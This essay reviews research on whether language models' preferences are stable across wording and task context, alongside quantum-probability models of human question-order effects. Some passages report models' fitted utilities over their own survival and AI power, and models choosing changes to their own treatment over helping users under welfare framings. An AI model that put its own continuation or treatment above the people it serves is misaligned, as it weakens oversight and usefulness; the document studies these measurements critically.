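People valued the region and their local watershed about equally, and the small differences are within the margin of error. Sonnet 5's two reversals are not significant either. This evidence gives little reason to call the older models' failures distinctly non-human.

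A tendency to vote yes can also make the test uninformative. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first trials, even when the cost was $3,000 a year for a household with an income of $75,000, so we can't tell from those votes whether it values one policy more than another. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" first and have not yet tried the reverse order.

The "less is more" effect is also similar to the conjunction fallacy. People who see only one version of a gamble find it more attractive when it includes a possible loss. Toubia and colleagues found this in both their human participants and the GPT-4.1-mini twins. Among Zhang and Ma's six models, Qwen 2.5 Max, Gemma and gpt-oss showed it, while the three DeepSeek models did not. In a related experiment from 1998, people judged an expensive scarf a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat cost more. This is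 less similar to the conjunction fallacy, because neither gift is part of the other. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports an extremely large version of the scarf effect in an early GPT model.

Extra detail in a description can raise a model's valuation even when the thing described stays the same. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), lengthening the description of a hotel room's harbour view nearly doubled what Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay for it, and more than quadrupled what GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 would pay. This resembles the effect of the detailed description of Linda, but strictly speaking it is a framing effect, because neither description is part of the other.

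Stated prices can conflict even when no bundle is involved. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models what a described customer would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and what price change would make the customer indifferent between two offers. If one flight is worth $300 to the customer and another is worth $220, and both cost the same, the price change should be $80. The models' answers were persistently inconsistent, especially between the two kinds of question, and no single set of values could reproduce them.

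There seems to be no direct test of whether models rate a detailed outcome above the general one that includes it. Such a rating would not always be a mistake. "The company tells its customers about the leak and compensates them" may well be better than "the company tells its customers about the leak", because the general statement leaves open whether anyone gets compensation. If a model values uncertain outcomes by their average, the utility of the general outcome A should be

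$$U(A)=P(B\mid A)\,U(A\text{ and }B)+P(\text{not }B\mid A)\,U(A\text{ and not }B)$$

where B is the added detail. The general outcome must then lie between its two detailed versions. Rating both "tells them and compensates them" and "tells them without compensation" above "tells them" would break this rule, whatever the model thinks of compensation. Researchers could check for it with fitted utilities, the numbers they already calculate from a model's pairwise choices.

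## Do a model's preferences survive a change in the surrounding task?

Checking fitted utilities for contradictions is worthwhile only if they describe the model and not just the questionnaire that produced them. The best-known evidence that they describe the model comes from *Utility Engineering*. A team from the Center for AI Safety and two American universities had 23 models choose one outcome from each of many pairs. The outcomes came from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. For each of the larger models, a single set of utilities reproduced the choices well. In the two models the team checked, the utilities stayed much the same when the team reworded the questions or relabelled the options.

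### How choices become utilities

The method follows a model of choice that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. Each outcome gets a mean utility μ and a spread σ. At every question, the respondent is assumed to draw a fresh value for each outcome from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and to pick the higher one. The probability of choosing x over y is then

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

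where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% at 0 and 84% at 1. If x has a mean of 1 and y a mean of 0.5, and both have a spread of 0.5, x wins 76% of the time. With spreads of 0.2, it wins 96% of the time. A computer searches for the means and spreads that best reproduce the observed choices. Only differences between means count, so the zero point is arbitrary.

A model without a consistent ranking would fit this formula badly. The fit improved steadily with model size, and circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) fell below 1% in the largest models. The utilities also predicted some answers outside the forced-choice format. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

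The team calculated exchange rates between goods by fitting a utility curve $U(N)=a\ln N+b$ to each good, where N is the quantity, and finding the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly.

The team tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for robustness by translating the questions, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request and replacing the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue. It also put the questions after long logs of software work that had nothing to do with the outcomes. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. But none of the changes made the choice part of a different task.

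### Fifteen countries and five writing tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asking five models to make choices in five deployment contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and the bare question with no writing task. A line before the options named the task, and a line after them instructed the model to work on it and commit to an option. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and together they made more than 1.2 million choices.

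An earlier audit by Francisco Kerche and colleagues had concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North, the richer and mostly Western countries. In their first experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries on four questions of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or more beautiful people, and two factual ones about democracy and life expectancy. Each model compared every pair of countries 20 times in each option order, in every context.

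The researchers then tested whether a model's choices differed between pairs of contexts. They ran similar tests on Llama-3.3-70B after paraphrasing the lines that set the task and after changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are.

| What changed | Models | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | All five | 111 of 300 (37%) |
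| Deployment context | Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the task lines | Llama-3.3-70B | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Sampling temperature | Llama-3.3-70B | 8 of 150 (5%) |

About 5% of these comparisons would be significant by chance, so temperature apparently had no effect and paraphrasing had little. But the paraphrases were mild. The Reddit line, for example, changed from "writing" a post to "composing" one. A bolder rewording might have shifted more choices.

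A statistically significant difference can also be small. On the two factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B's choices differed significantly between contexts in 5 of 20 comparisons, but the model ranked all seven northern countries above all eight southern ones in every context.

Answers on matters of taste shifted more. Trhlik and colleagues measured northern bias as the average rank of the southern countries minus that of the northern ones, with a maximum of 7.5. For Llama-3.3-70B it was 2.7 with the bare question, 2.6 in a news article, 2.2 in a Reddit post or school essay, and 0.7 in a vlog script. Paraphrasing never changed it by more than about a third of a position. Qwen, Mistral and Claude instead leaned towards the Global South on these questions.

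These tests used only the choices that were the same in both option orders. Claude's choices matched across the two orders in 92% of cases with the bare question but in 72% when it was writing a Reddit post. A change of task can therefore make a model's choices more random or more dependent on option order, as well as shifting them in one direction.

### A stable ranking with unstable details

The second experiment used 50 outcomes of the kind used in *Utility Engineering* and fitted a separate set of utilities for each context. The correlation between the rankings from two contexts averaged 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another.

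These results are compatible, as an invented example with seven outcomes shows.

| Outcome | Utility, bare question | Utility, news article |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for Alzheimer's disease | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| One death averted in region A | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One death averted in region B | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| You receive $100 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| You owe $10,000 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Nuclear war | −3.0 | −3.0 |

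Only the two regions trade places, and each moves by one position. The rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{7\times 48}=0.96$$

where d is the number of places an outcome moves and n is the number of outcomes. Yet the model has reversed its preference between the regions. A death averted in region A was worth 3 times as much as $100 with the bare question (1.2 ÷ 0.4) and is worth only 1.25 times as much in the news article (1.0 ÷ 0.8), a 2.4-fold change.

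Outcomes in a longer list can move even further with little effect on the correlation. With 50 outcomes, the correlation would still be about 0.96 if nearly every outcome moved four places. Nuclear war stays near the bottom and a cure for Alzheimer's near the top whatever the model is writing, and such extremes keep the correlation high. The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* have the same limitation because they also rely on correlations across a whole list. They show that the broad order survived rewording, but preferences between outcomes the model values almost equally could have reversed without lowering the correlations much.

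Two of the headline figures overstate the effect of a typical change of task. The five contexts form ten pairs, and an outcome counted towards the 60.8% if it changed significantly between any of them. For a single outcome and a single pair of contexts, the chance of a significant change was 21.9%. The 2.47 figure compares the highest of five ratios with the lowest, whereas the typical change between two contexts was 1.55-fold.

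The ratios also differ from the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*, which are the quantities of one good that match a quantity of another. Trhlik and colleagues instead divide one utility by another after setting "no change" to zero. They found that the ratio of the utility of a human life to that of a fixed sum of money varied 1.89-fold, and concluded that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. That doesn't follow if the utility curve is logarithmic. If $a=0.2$ for money, raising the utility of a life by 0.2 multiplies its dollar equivalent by about 2.7, so the change in dollars could be much larger or smaller than the change in the ratio. Ratios also become erratic when the denominator is close to zero. On average across the models, they varied more than 20-fold in a tenth of outcome pairs.

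Written reasoning seems to account for part of the variation. Trhlik and colleagues repeated the utility experiment on Qwen with one-line answers and no reasoning, as in the original method. The median variation in its ratios fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold, and the share of significant rank changes fell from 29.4% to 18.8%. When they repeated the country experiment in a similar way with Llama-3.3-70B, the number of significant differences rose from 22 to 41 out of 60. The model's answers had become more consistent, which makes small shifts easier to detect. But the drop in northern bias between the bare question and the vlog script halved, from 2.0 positions to 1.0.

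The paraphrase and temperature checks covered only the countries, so it is unknown how many of the 50 outcomes would change rank if only the wording of the task changed.

### Which outcomes moved most

| Group of outcomes | Average change in rank between two contexts | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Animals saved from death | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human life in different regions | 2.9 | 24% |
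| The model's own survival and values | 2.7 | 22% |
| AI systems gaining power | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money and debt | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% |

Trhlik and colleagues attribute the pattern to how objectively grounded each choice is. Nearly everyone agrees that nuclear war is worse than a housing crash, but no fact settles whether saving 100 dolphins is better than saving 100 elephants.

Another possible explanation is how closely the outcomes are spaced in utility. The human-life group consists of 14 very similar outcomes: one death averted, or one healthy year of life added, in each of seven regions. Their utilities are presumably close together, so a small shift can reorder them. The world events lie far apart, as the researchers point out, so they would keep their order under much larger shifts. Comparing changes in utility instead of rank would help separate the two explanations.

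The groups that moved most include those that the most alarming claims about models' values are based on. Trhlik and colleagues report that, for six of the seven regions, Claude ranked stopping an AI system from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in a vlog script and for none in the other contexts. Someone who tested only one of these contexts could have reported that result as Claude's view.

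It is less clear whether more capable models are more sensitive to context. Rank changes were statistically significant most often for Claude (33%) and least often for Llama-3.1-8B (12%), but the average change was almost the same size, at 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude's shifts may have been easier to distinguish from noise. However, Claude's utility ratios varied more, by a median factor of 3.68 compared with 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B.

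### The bare question is also a context

Two experiments give reason to doubt that a model's answers to the bare question are its real preferences and that other contexts distort them. If each task pulled the answers away from the real preferences in a different direction, one might expect the bare-question results to lie somewhere in the middle. In the utility experiment, however, the bare question produced the second most unusual rankings, after the Reddit post. In the country experiment, all five models leaned further towards the Global North with the bare question than they did on average.

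The models' reasoning about the bare question was also distinctively formal, closer to a school essay than to a vlog script, and contained more hedging than in any other context. Models writing a news article usually settled on a winner about halfway through their reasoning, but with the bare question they waited until the final third. When a question has no stated purpose, models apparently still write a particular kind of text, something like a cautious essay.

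The effect of context looks much smaller in ordinary writing. Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write 22,500 texts on topics such as law and physics, again in five contexts, and used automatic classifiers to score the texts' emotions and personality traits. The models' ranking on each trait changed with the context, but the typical text differed from a reference text by only about 0.3 percentage points, so tiny differences were enough to change the ranking.

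### Who asks the question

A writing task changes many things at once, including the audience, the tone and the purpose. Anthropic ran narrower tests for its April 2026 system card, a report on the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview.

In one test, Anthropic had a model repeatedly choose which of two tasks it would rather do, drawing on 3,600 tasks that a user might request, from debugging code to covert sabotage. Anthropic converted the choices into ratings like those of chess players, then changed the framing. In one version, other AI agents would pick up any tasks the model left. In others, the model chose the task that seemed most enjoyable or most engaging. The ratings under these framings correlated at between 0.73 and 0.89. When the model chose the task that seemed most helpful, the correlation with its ordinary preferences fell to 0.48.

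The low figure isn't a sign of instability, because a respondent who understood both questions could well give different answers about what they want to do and what would help most. The higher figures are probably due in part to extreme items, as are the correlations for the 50 outcomes. The list included harmful requests, such as plans to harass a neighbour, and these were at the bottom for every model tested.

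In the second test, the model chose between a change to its own treatment that it had suggested in earlier interviews and being useful to someone, for instance by saving a user several hours of work. Anthropic would adopt the change if the model chose it. The table shows how often three models chose changes to their own treatment.

| Framing | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
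| Plain question | 59% | 47% | 40% |
| The question comes from Anthropic's model welfare team | 83% | 80% | 45% |
| A note says that training may lead models to undervalue their welfare | 91% | 90% | 57% |

(One passage of the system card gives Mythos Preview's last two figures the other way round. The order here agrees with the card's main result and with the other two models.)

Mythos Preview's answers were consistent within a framing. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and only 8% of answers disagreed with the model's majority answer. If its answers to the plain question were equally consistent, a rise from 59% to 83% means that about a quarter of its choices changed when the welfare team introduced itself. Averaging over wordings and option orders would not have revealed this, because the framing shifts every version in the same direction.

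The three models ranked in the same order in every framing, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any of the percentages. One of Mythos Preview's priorities was also more stable than the percentages suggest. Even when the welfare team was asking, it chose its own treatment over preventing a minor harm, such as a user receiving an insult, only 12% of the time.

People also adjust their answers to what an interviewer seems to want, and the framings gave the model many cues about which answer was wanted. The note about training is nearly an argument for one of the answers. Sensitivity to framing may also differ between recent models. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on later welfare interviews, Claude Mythos 5 was reasonably robust to framing, but less so than Claude Opus 4.8.

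### When the added text means nothing

Irrelevant context can change a model's answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings in front of questions from four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They compared each model's accuracy on every question with and without the strings, using 20 answers per condition.

If $\Delta_i$ is the change in accuracy on question i and there are N questions, then

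$$\text{average change}=\frac1N\sum_i\Delta_i,\qquad \text{instability}=\frac1N\sum_i\lvert\Delta_i\rvert$$

A gain of 40 points on one question and a loss of 40 on another give an average change of 0 and an instability of 40. Random sampling alone would produce some instability, so the researchers estimated that amount and subtracted it. They made the same correction to a third measure, the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

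| Model and test | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4.20, MMLU-Pro | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

Grok's overall accuracy barely changed, because gains on other questions offset a 21-point drop on a tenth of them. Adding web pages or earlier, unrelated questions had similar effects on GPT-5.4, and the instability tended to grow with the length of the added text. Longer reasoning reduced it somewhat.

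These questions have right answers, so the experiment doesn't directly measure values. But it is a reason to doubt that the software logs in *Utility Engineering* left every preference unchanged, since the overall correlations could have hidden changes in both directions. Preferences between options that a model rates almost equally would be most likely to flip. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy changed more on questions where a model had been unsure without the added text, although the relationship was modest (a rank correlation of 0.21) and the model's uncertainty did not predict whether it would improve or get worse.

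Adding text of any kind probably wouldn't produce most of the shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found. Random letter strings affected different questions in different models, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. The vlog script moved all five models towards the Global South, using two short lines rather than thousands of tokens. A line of similar length about an irrelevant topic, such as the weather, would have been a useful control.

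### A changed preference or a changed reading of the task?

If the meaning of the task is what matters, the model may weigh the outcomes differently when it writes a vlog script, or it may weigh them as before and choose what it thinks the script needs. Trhlik and colleagues say that their experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, and that their conclusion about context holds either way.

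The second possibility is easy to imagine. A vlog script is written in the first person, but "I" refers to whoever will read it aloud. A ghostwriter who praises Brazil in such a script doesn't reveal a liking for Brazil. The outcomes add to the ambiguity because many of them are about "you". A model writing a Reddit post could take "you" in "You owe someone $10,000" to mean itself or the person posting. Claude ranked debts and a housing crash higher when writing for Reddit than in other contexts, perhaps because they made better stories.

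The choices a model makes while doing a task for a user are better evidence for some claims than for others. Its choices in vlog scripts are enough to show which countries it will praise in them. But a choice made on a user's behalf is weak evidence that the model values its own survival above a stranger's life, because that claim is about what it would pursue across tasks. The same doubt applies when the model is asked directly, without a surrounding task, since it may be giving the answer expected of a careful assistant.

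To narrow this down, a researcher could ask the model in a fresh session which option a typical vlog script would favour. If its predictions matched the shifts, the simpler explanation would be that the model had read the task differently. The researcher could also keep the writing task but tell the model that its choice will not appear in the text and that nobody else will act on it. If the model believed this and the shift persisted, it would be harder to attribute the shift to ghostwriting.

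## How does quantum probability explain these effects in people?

Quantum probability theory derives two seemingly unrelated faults in human judgement, question-order effects and the conjunction fallacy, from the same few assumptions. It uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics but not the physics. Khrennikov (2023), in *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling*, calls such models "quantum-like" to distinguish them from attempts to find quantum processes in the brain. The models don't depend on whether such processes play any part in thinking. They don't need a quantum computer either, so the same mathematics could describe a language model on ordinary chips if its answers had the right pattern.

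### How a state becomes an answer

The standard version is the projective model, which Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, built from four rules:

1. A person's beliefs are an arrow of length 1, the state vector, in a space of two or more dimensions.
2. Each possible answer to a question is a subspace. In the simplest case this is a line through the origin, but it can be a plane or something larger.
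3. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection (its shadow) on that subspace.
4. Giving the answer replaces the arrow with its projection, stretched back to length 1.

In two dimensions, an arrow of length 1 at an angle φ to the line for an answer has a projection of length cos φ on that line, so the probability of the answer is cos²φ. The lines for "yes" and "no" are at right angles, so the other answer has probability sin²φ, and the two probabilities add up to 1.

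Order effects come from the fourth rule. The first answer moves the arrow, so the second question starts from a different state. Two questions are compatible if they use the same set of axes, and then their order makes no difference. If one set is tilted against the other, the questions are incompatible and their order can matter. Wang and Busemeyer add in their later paper on complementarity that a person who is certain about one of two incompatible questions must be uncertain about the other.

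The theory is a mathematical version of the view that people construct their preferences while answering. Wang and Busemeyer expect incompatibility mainly when a combination of questions is new or unusual and people must work out an answer on the spot. They thought practice weakened order effects during election campaigns. In the theory, such practice gives people a common set of axes for both questions.

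### Linda in two dimensions

Put the "bank teller" axis at 0° and the "feminist" axis at 50°. Someone who has just read Linda's description has a state at 80°, which is 30° from "feminist" and 80° from "bank teller". Then

$$P(\text{bank teller})=\cos^2 80^\circ=0.03$$

$$P(\text{feminist, then bank teller})=\cos^2 30^\circ\times\cos^2 50^\circ=0.75\times0.41=0.31$$

The second line uses 50° because a "yes" to "feminist" has moved the state onto that axis. In the model, the conjunction is about ten times as probable as "bank teller" alone. Informally, it is hard to imagine Linda as a bank teller from her description alone, but easier after thinking of her as a feminist, because a feminist might have any job.

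These angles are illustrative and do not come from data. The result also depends on the theory's assumption that people consider the more likely trait first. Someone who started with "bank teller" would arrive at 0.03 × 0.41 = 0.01 and commit no fallacy.

A double fallacy is impossible here. The probability of the conjunction is 0.75 multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so it can't exceed the 0.75 for "feminist". The same limit applies with more dimensions, because a projection is never longer than the original arrow. Yet people often committed double fallacies in the election experiment that Imannezhad and colleagues used.

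### Deriving the QQ equality

The theory's most precise prediction is about how often the answers to two yes/no questions disagree. Let P be the projector for "yes" to question A, the operation that projects a state onto the subspace for that answer, and let Q be the projector for "yes" to question B. The projectors for "no" are I − P and I − Q, where I is the operation that changes nothing. Projecting twice onto the same subspace is the same as projecting once, so PP = P and QQ = Q.

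The probability of "yes" to A followed by "no" to B is the squared length of (I − Q)Pψ, where ψ is the state. This equals ⟨ψ|P(I − Q)P|ψ⟩, the average of the operator P(I − Q)P in that state. The operators for the two kinds of disagreement are

$$\text{yes, then no:}\quad P(I-Q)P=P-PQP$$

$$\text{no, then yes:}\quad (I-P)Q(I-P)=Q-PQ-QP+PQP$$

Adding them cancels PQP and leaves

$$P+Q-PQ-QP$$

Swapping P and Q leaves this expression unchanged. The total probability of disagreement must therefore be the same whichever question comes first:

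$$p(A_yB_n)+p(A_nB_y)=p(B_yA_n)+p(B_nA_y)$$

This is the QQ equality, which holds for any state, angle or number of dimensions. It still holds when averaged over people who differ in these respects, because it is a sum of proportions, so researchers can test it on survey data without fitting any parameters.

Under the equality, reversing the questions can move people from answering no to both to answering yes to both. It can also change which question people say yes to when they say yes to only one. But it can't change the total share who say yes to one and no to the other. The table shows the 879 people in the Clinton–Gore poll who answered yes or no to each question.

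| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| Yes to Gore only | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No to both | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |
| Total disagreement | 0.2214 | 0.2246 |

Putting Gore first raised the share of people who trusted both men by 7 points, while disagreement changed by only 0.3 points.

The same algebra gives the size of each order effect. Let s be the real part of ⟨ψ|PQ|ψ⟩, which measures how much the projections onto the two "yes" answers overlap. Then

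$$\text{disagreement}=p(A_y)+p(B_y)-2s$$

$$\text{change in yes to }A=2\,[\,p(B_yA_y)-s\,],\qquad \text{change in yes to }B=2\,[\,p(A_yB_y)-s\,]$$

where each change is the rate when the question comes second minus the rate when it comes first. For Clinton and Gore, s is about 0.537. The share saying yes to both was above this when Gore came first, so Clinton gains about 5 points from coming second. It was below this when Clinton came first, so Gore loses about 9. (Gallup's 7 and 8 points include the people left out of the table.)

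Both ratings rise if both shares are above s, and fall if both are below it. The model can therefore produce all four patterns in Moore's review of polls, including the contrast between Gingrich and Dole. But it doesn't predict which pattern a new pair of questions will show, because s is calculated from the answers to those questions. It does predict that the same value of s will fit both questions, which is another way of stating the QQ equality.

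### Tests of the equality in people

Wang and Busemeyer first tested the equality on Moore's four Gallup polls and two laboratory experiments of their own.

| Questions | People | Disagreement in one order | In the other | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty of Clinton and Gore | 879 | 22.1% | 22.5% | No |
| Honesty of Gingrich and Dole | 814 | 40.3% | 40.6% | No |
| Racial hostility (Gallup) | 945 | 17.9% | 19.8% | No |
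| Rose and Jackson | 968 | 34.2% | 19.1% | Yes |
| Racial hostility (laboratory) | 224 | 35.3% | 27.8% | No |
| Affirmative action (laboratory) | 224 | 20.3% | 16.0% | No |

The poll on the baseball players Rose and Jackson differed from the model's prediction by 15 points. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the model should fail here because the interviewer introduced each question with information about that player's gambling scandal. The prediction assumes that only the first answer changes the respondent's state before the second question. This exception is reasonable, but they proposed it after the poll was published.

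A survey with a third question between the two provides similar evidence. The news service Inside Science reports that the equality failed in that survey, as the researchers had predicted, but held whenever the two questions were asked back to back.

The laboratory results are weak support for the quantum explanation. The 7.6-point gap on racial hostility passes the test only because the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero. Even the Clinton–Gore poll could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about 5.5 points, so the match to within 0.3 points is partly luck.

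Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) later ran a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and the two laboratory experiments. They report strong support for the equality. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), who are critics, reanalysed the same 72 datasets in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* and agree that the equality held in all of them.

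This is an impressive record for a prediction with no adjustable parameters, but the 72 datasets are not 72 independent tests. In Boyer-Kassem and colleagues' list, 26 datasets pair the president's approval rating with satisfaction with the country, and another 15 pair the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress, so two pairs of questions account for 41 of the 72. Some datasets show no order effect and therefore satisfy the equality automatically. The most informative cases are those in which order changes the answers a lot but the rate of disagreement between the two answers stays the same.

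The surveys are good evidence that the equality holds, at least roughly, when people answer two attitude questions in a row. They are weaker evidence that the quantum model explains why, since some classical models also satisfy the equality.

### Is one angle enough?

The two-dimensional version makes stronger predictions than the QQ equality, and most surveys contradict them. After any answer in that version, the state lies on one of the axes. The chance of each second answer then depends only on δ, the angle between the two "yes" axes, and four conditional probabilities must be equal:

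$$p(B_y|A_y)=p(A_y|B_y)=p(B_n|A_n)=p(A_n|B_n)=\cos^2\delta$$

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call these the Grand Reciprocity equations. In the Clinton–Gore poll, 92% of those who said yes to Clinton then said yes to Gore, but 74% of those who said yes to Gore then said yes to Clinton. Of those who said no to Clinton, 62% then said no to Gore, while 89% of those who said no to Gore then said no to Clinton. Because these four percentages differ, no single angle can produce them all.

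Of the 72 datasets, 65 failed at least one of these comparisons after a strict correction for multiple tests. The other seven showed no order effect, so a classical model can explain them. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues conclude that the simplest quantum model is either wrong or unnecessary for every dataset.

Their conclusion needs qualifying because a survey combines answers from different people. They argue that the equations also hold for a population in which the angle varies from person to person. That is true of the unweighted average of everyone's conditional probabilities, but a survey measures a weighted average, in which people who were more likely to give the first answer count for more.

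A survey's pooled results can violate the equations even when every respondent satisfies them. Suppose half the respondents say yes to A with probability 0.8, and their second answer matches their first 90% of the time. The other half say yes to A with probability 0.2, and their answers match 50% of the time. Of everyone who says yes to A, 82% then say yes to B, but of everyone who says no to A, only 58% then say no to B.

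The surveys therefore rule out a single angle shared by everyone, but not a population of simple individuals with different angles. To check for the latter, researchers would have to ask one person the same pair of questions many times. This is difficult because people remember their answers, but it is much easier with a language model.

Supporters of the theory never relied on the two-dimensional version, which they describe as a toy. In the general model, an answer is a larger subspace, such as a plane, and the Grand Reciprocity equations no longer follow. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept this reply but ask what the extra dimensions represent. If a plane combines two elementary answers that the question does not distinguish, researchers should be able to find questions that do distinguish them and test the equations on those. They cite two leading proponents of the theory, who write that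 dimensionality "is not a free parameter".

Moving to larger subspaces also gives up a useful test. In two dimensions, the angles between questions A and B and between B and C determine the angle between A and C, so two order effects would predict a third. Wang and Busemeyer describe this as a strong test of their model, but it requires the two-dimensional version, which fails on most of the data.

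### Giving the same answer twice

Another objection concerns repeated questions. In the projective model, someone asked A twice in a row will certainly give the same answer, because the first answer leaves their state in the subspace for that answer. If an incompatible question comes in between, the second answer to A should no longer be certain to match the first.

In the Linda example, take someone who says she is a feminist, then answers the bank teller question, then hears the feminist question again. The chance of a second "yes" is

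$$\underbrace{0.41\times0.41}_{\text{after yes to bank teller}}+\underbrace{0.59\times0.59}_{\text{after no to bank teller}}\approx0.52$$

The projective model therefore predicts that barely half of these people will repeat an answer they gave moments earlier. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, argue that for a large class of questions people give the same answer again, whatever they were asked in between. Busemeyer, one of the model's main developers, was among the researchers who raised the problem.

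The conflict does not depend on the choice of angles. Suppose that people who say "yes" to A and then "yes" to B always say "yes" to A when asked again. Then projecting onto A (P) and then B (Q) must leave the state inside A, so PQP = QP. Reversing the order of the operators on both sides gives PQP = PQ. Hence PQ = QP, so the questions are compatible and have no order effect.

One reply is that people don't always repeat their answers. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, asked 325 participants question A, then B, then A again, for 12 sets of issues that earlier work had found to be incompatible. They report that the answers to A became uncertain after B, as the projective model predicts. People also change their answers because they are careless or have no firm view, so these changes support the model only if they are more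 common after an incompatible question than after an unrelated one.

There is little evidence on either side. In his 2023 review, Khrennikov treats repetition as a normal feature of opinion polls but knows of only one experiment on it, apparently this one. He notes that other researchers have questioned that experiment's design.

Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, offer the other reply, which is to replace the rule for how an answer changes the state. A quantum instrument gives each answer x its own transformation $\mathcal I_x$. With the state written as a matrix ρ,

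$$p(x)=\operatorname{Tr}[\mathcal I_x(\rho)],\qquad \rho\;\rightarrow\;\frac{\mathcal I_x(\rho)}{\operatorname{Tr}[\mathcal I_x(\rho)]}$$

where Tr is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. Projection is the special case $\mathcal I_x(\rho)=P\rho P$. Other instruments give the same answer probabilities but change the state differently, and Ozawa and Khrennikov use this freedom to combine order effects with perfect repetition. They later proved that a model of this kind can satisfy the QQ equality as well.

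A simple example shows why instruments can do this. Imagine that part of a person's state is a notepad. The first time a question comes up, the person answers based on their whole state, including what is already on the notepad, and writes the answer down. If the question comes up again, they read out that answer. With this purely classical mechanism, the person always gives the same answer to a repeated question, but earlier answers can influence their answers to new questions in any way.

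### What the extra freedom costs

A model's degrees of freedom can be counted. Two yes/no questions have four possible pairs of answers in each order. The proportions of those four pairs add up to 1, so each order gives three independent numbers, and a survey that uses both orders gives six.

| Version of the model | Numbers it can adjust | Equations it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are lines in two dimensions | 3 | Grand Reciprocity, which implies the QQ equality |
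| Answers are larger subspaces | 5 | The QQ equality |
| Any quantum instruments | 6 | None |

The middle version also puts bounds on some of the six numbers, but its only exact prediction is the QQ equality. A model with unrestricted instruments can satisfy the equality but doesn't predict it, so it doesn't explain why survey after survey satisfies it.

Tull and Ozawa (2026) prove in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* that essentially any data from questions asked in sequence fit some classical instrument, a rule that updates a person's state after each question without quantum mathematics. Classical instruments are a special case of quantum ones, so an unrestricted quantum instrument can also fit essentially any such data, and a good fit is no evidence for the quantum theory. A good fit could be evidence if researchers specified the instrument before seeing the data, because the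 instrument could then turn out to be wrong.

Advocates sometimes credit the flexible instrument models with the success of the stricter projective model. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) calls the record of the QQ equality striking because the model has no free parameter to adjust if the equality fails, then presents instruments as a more fine-grained treatment. The lack of free parameters is a good argument for the projective model, but it doesn't apply to instruments in general.

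### Does the account work for Linda?

The projective model explains the conjunction fallacy only if "feminist" and "bank teller" are incompatible, so it must also predict an order effect between them. That effect must be at least as large as the fallacy, because the share saying yes to "bank teller" after the feminist question includes everyone who says yes to "feminist" and then yes to "bank teller". In the example with angles, the conjunction is 28 points more probable than "bank teller" alone, so asking about feminism first must raise the share saying yes to "bank teller" by at least 28 points. With those angles, it would rise from 3% to 46%.

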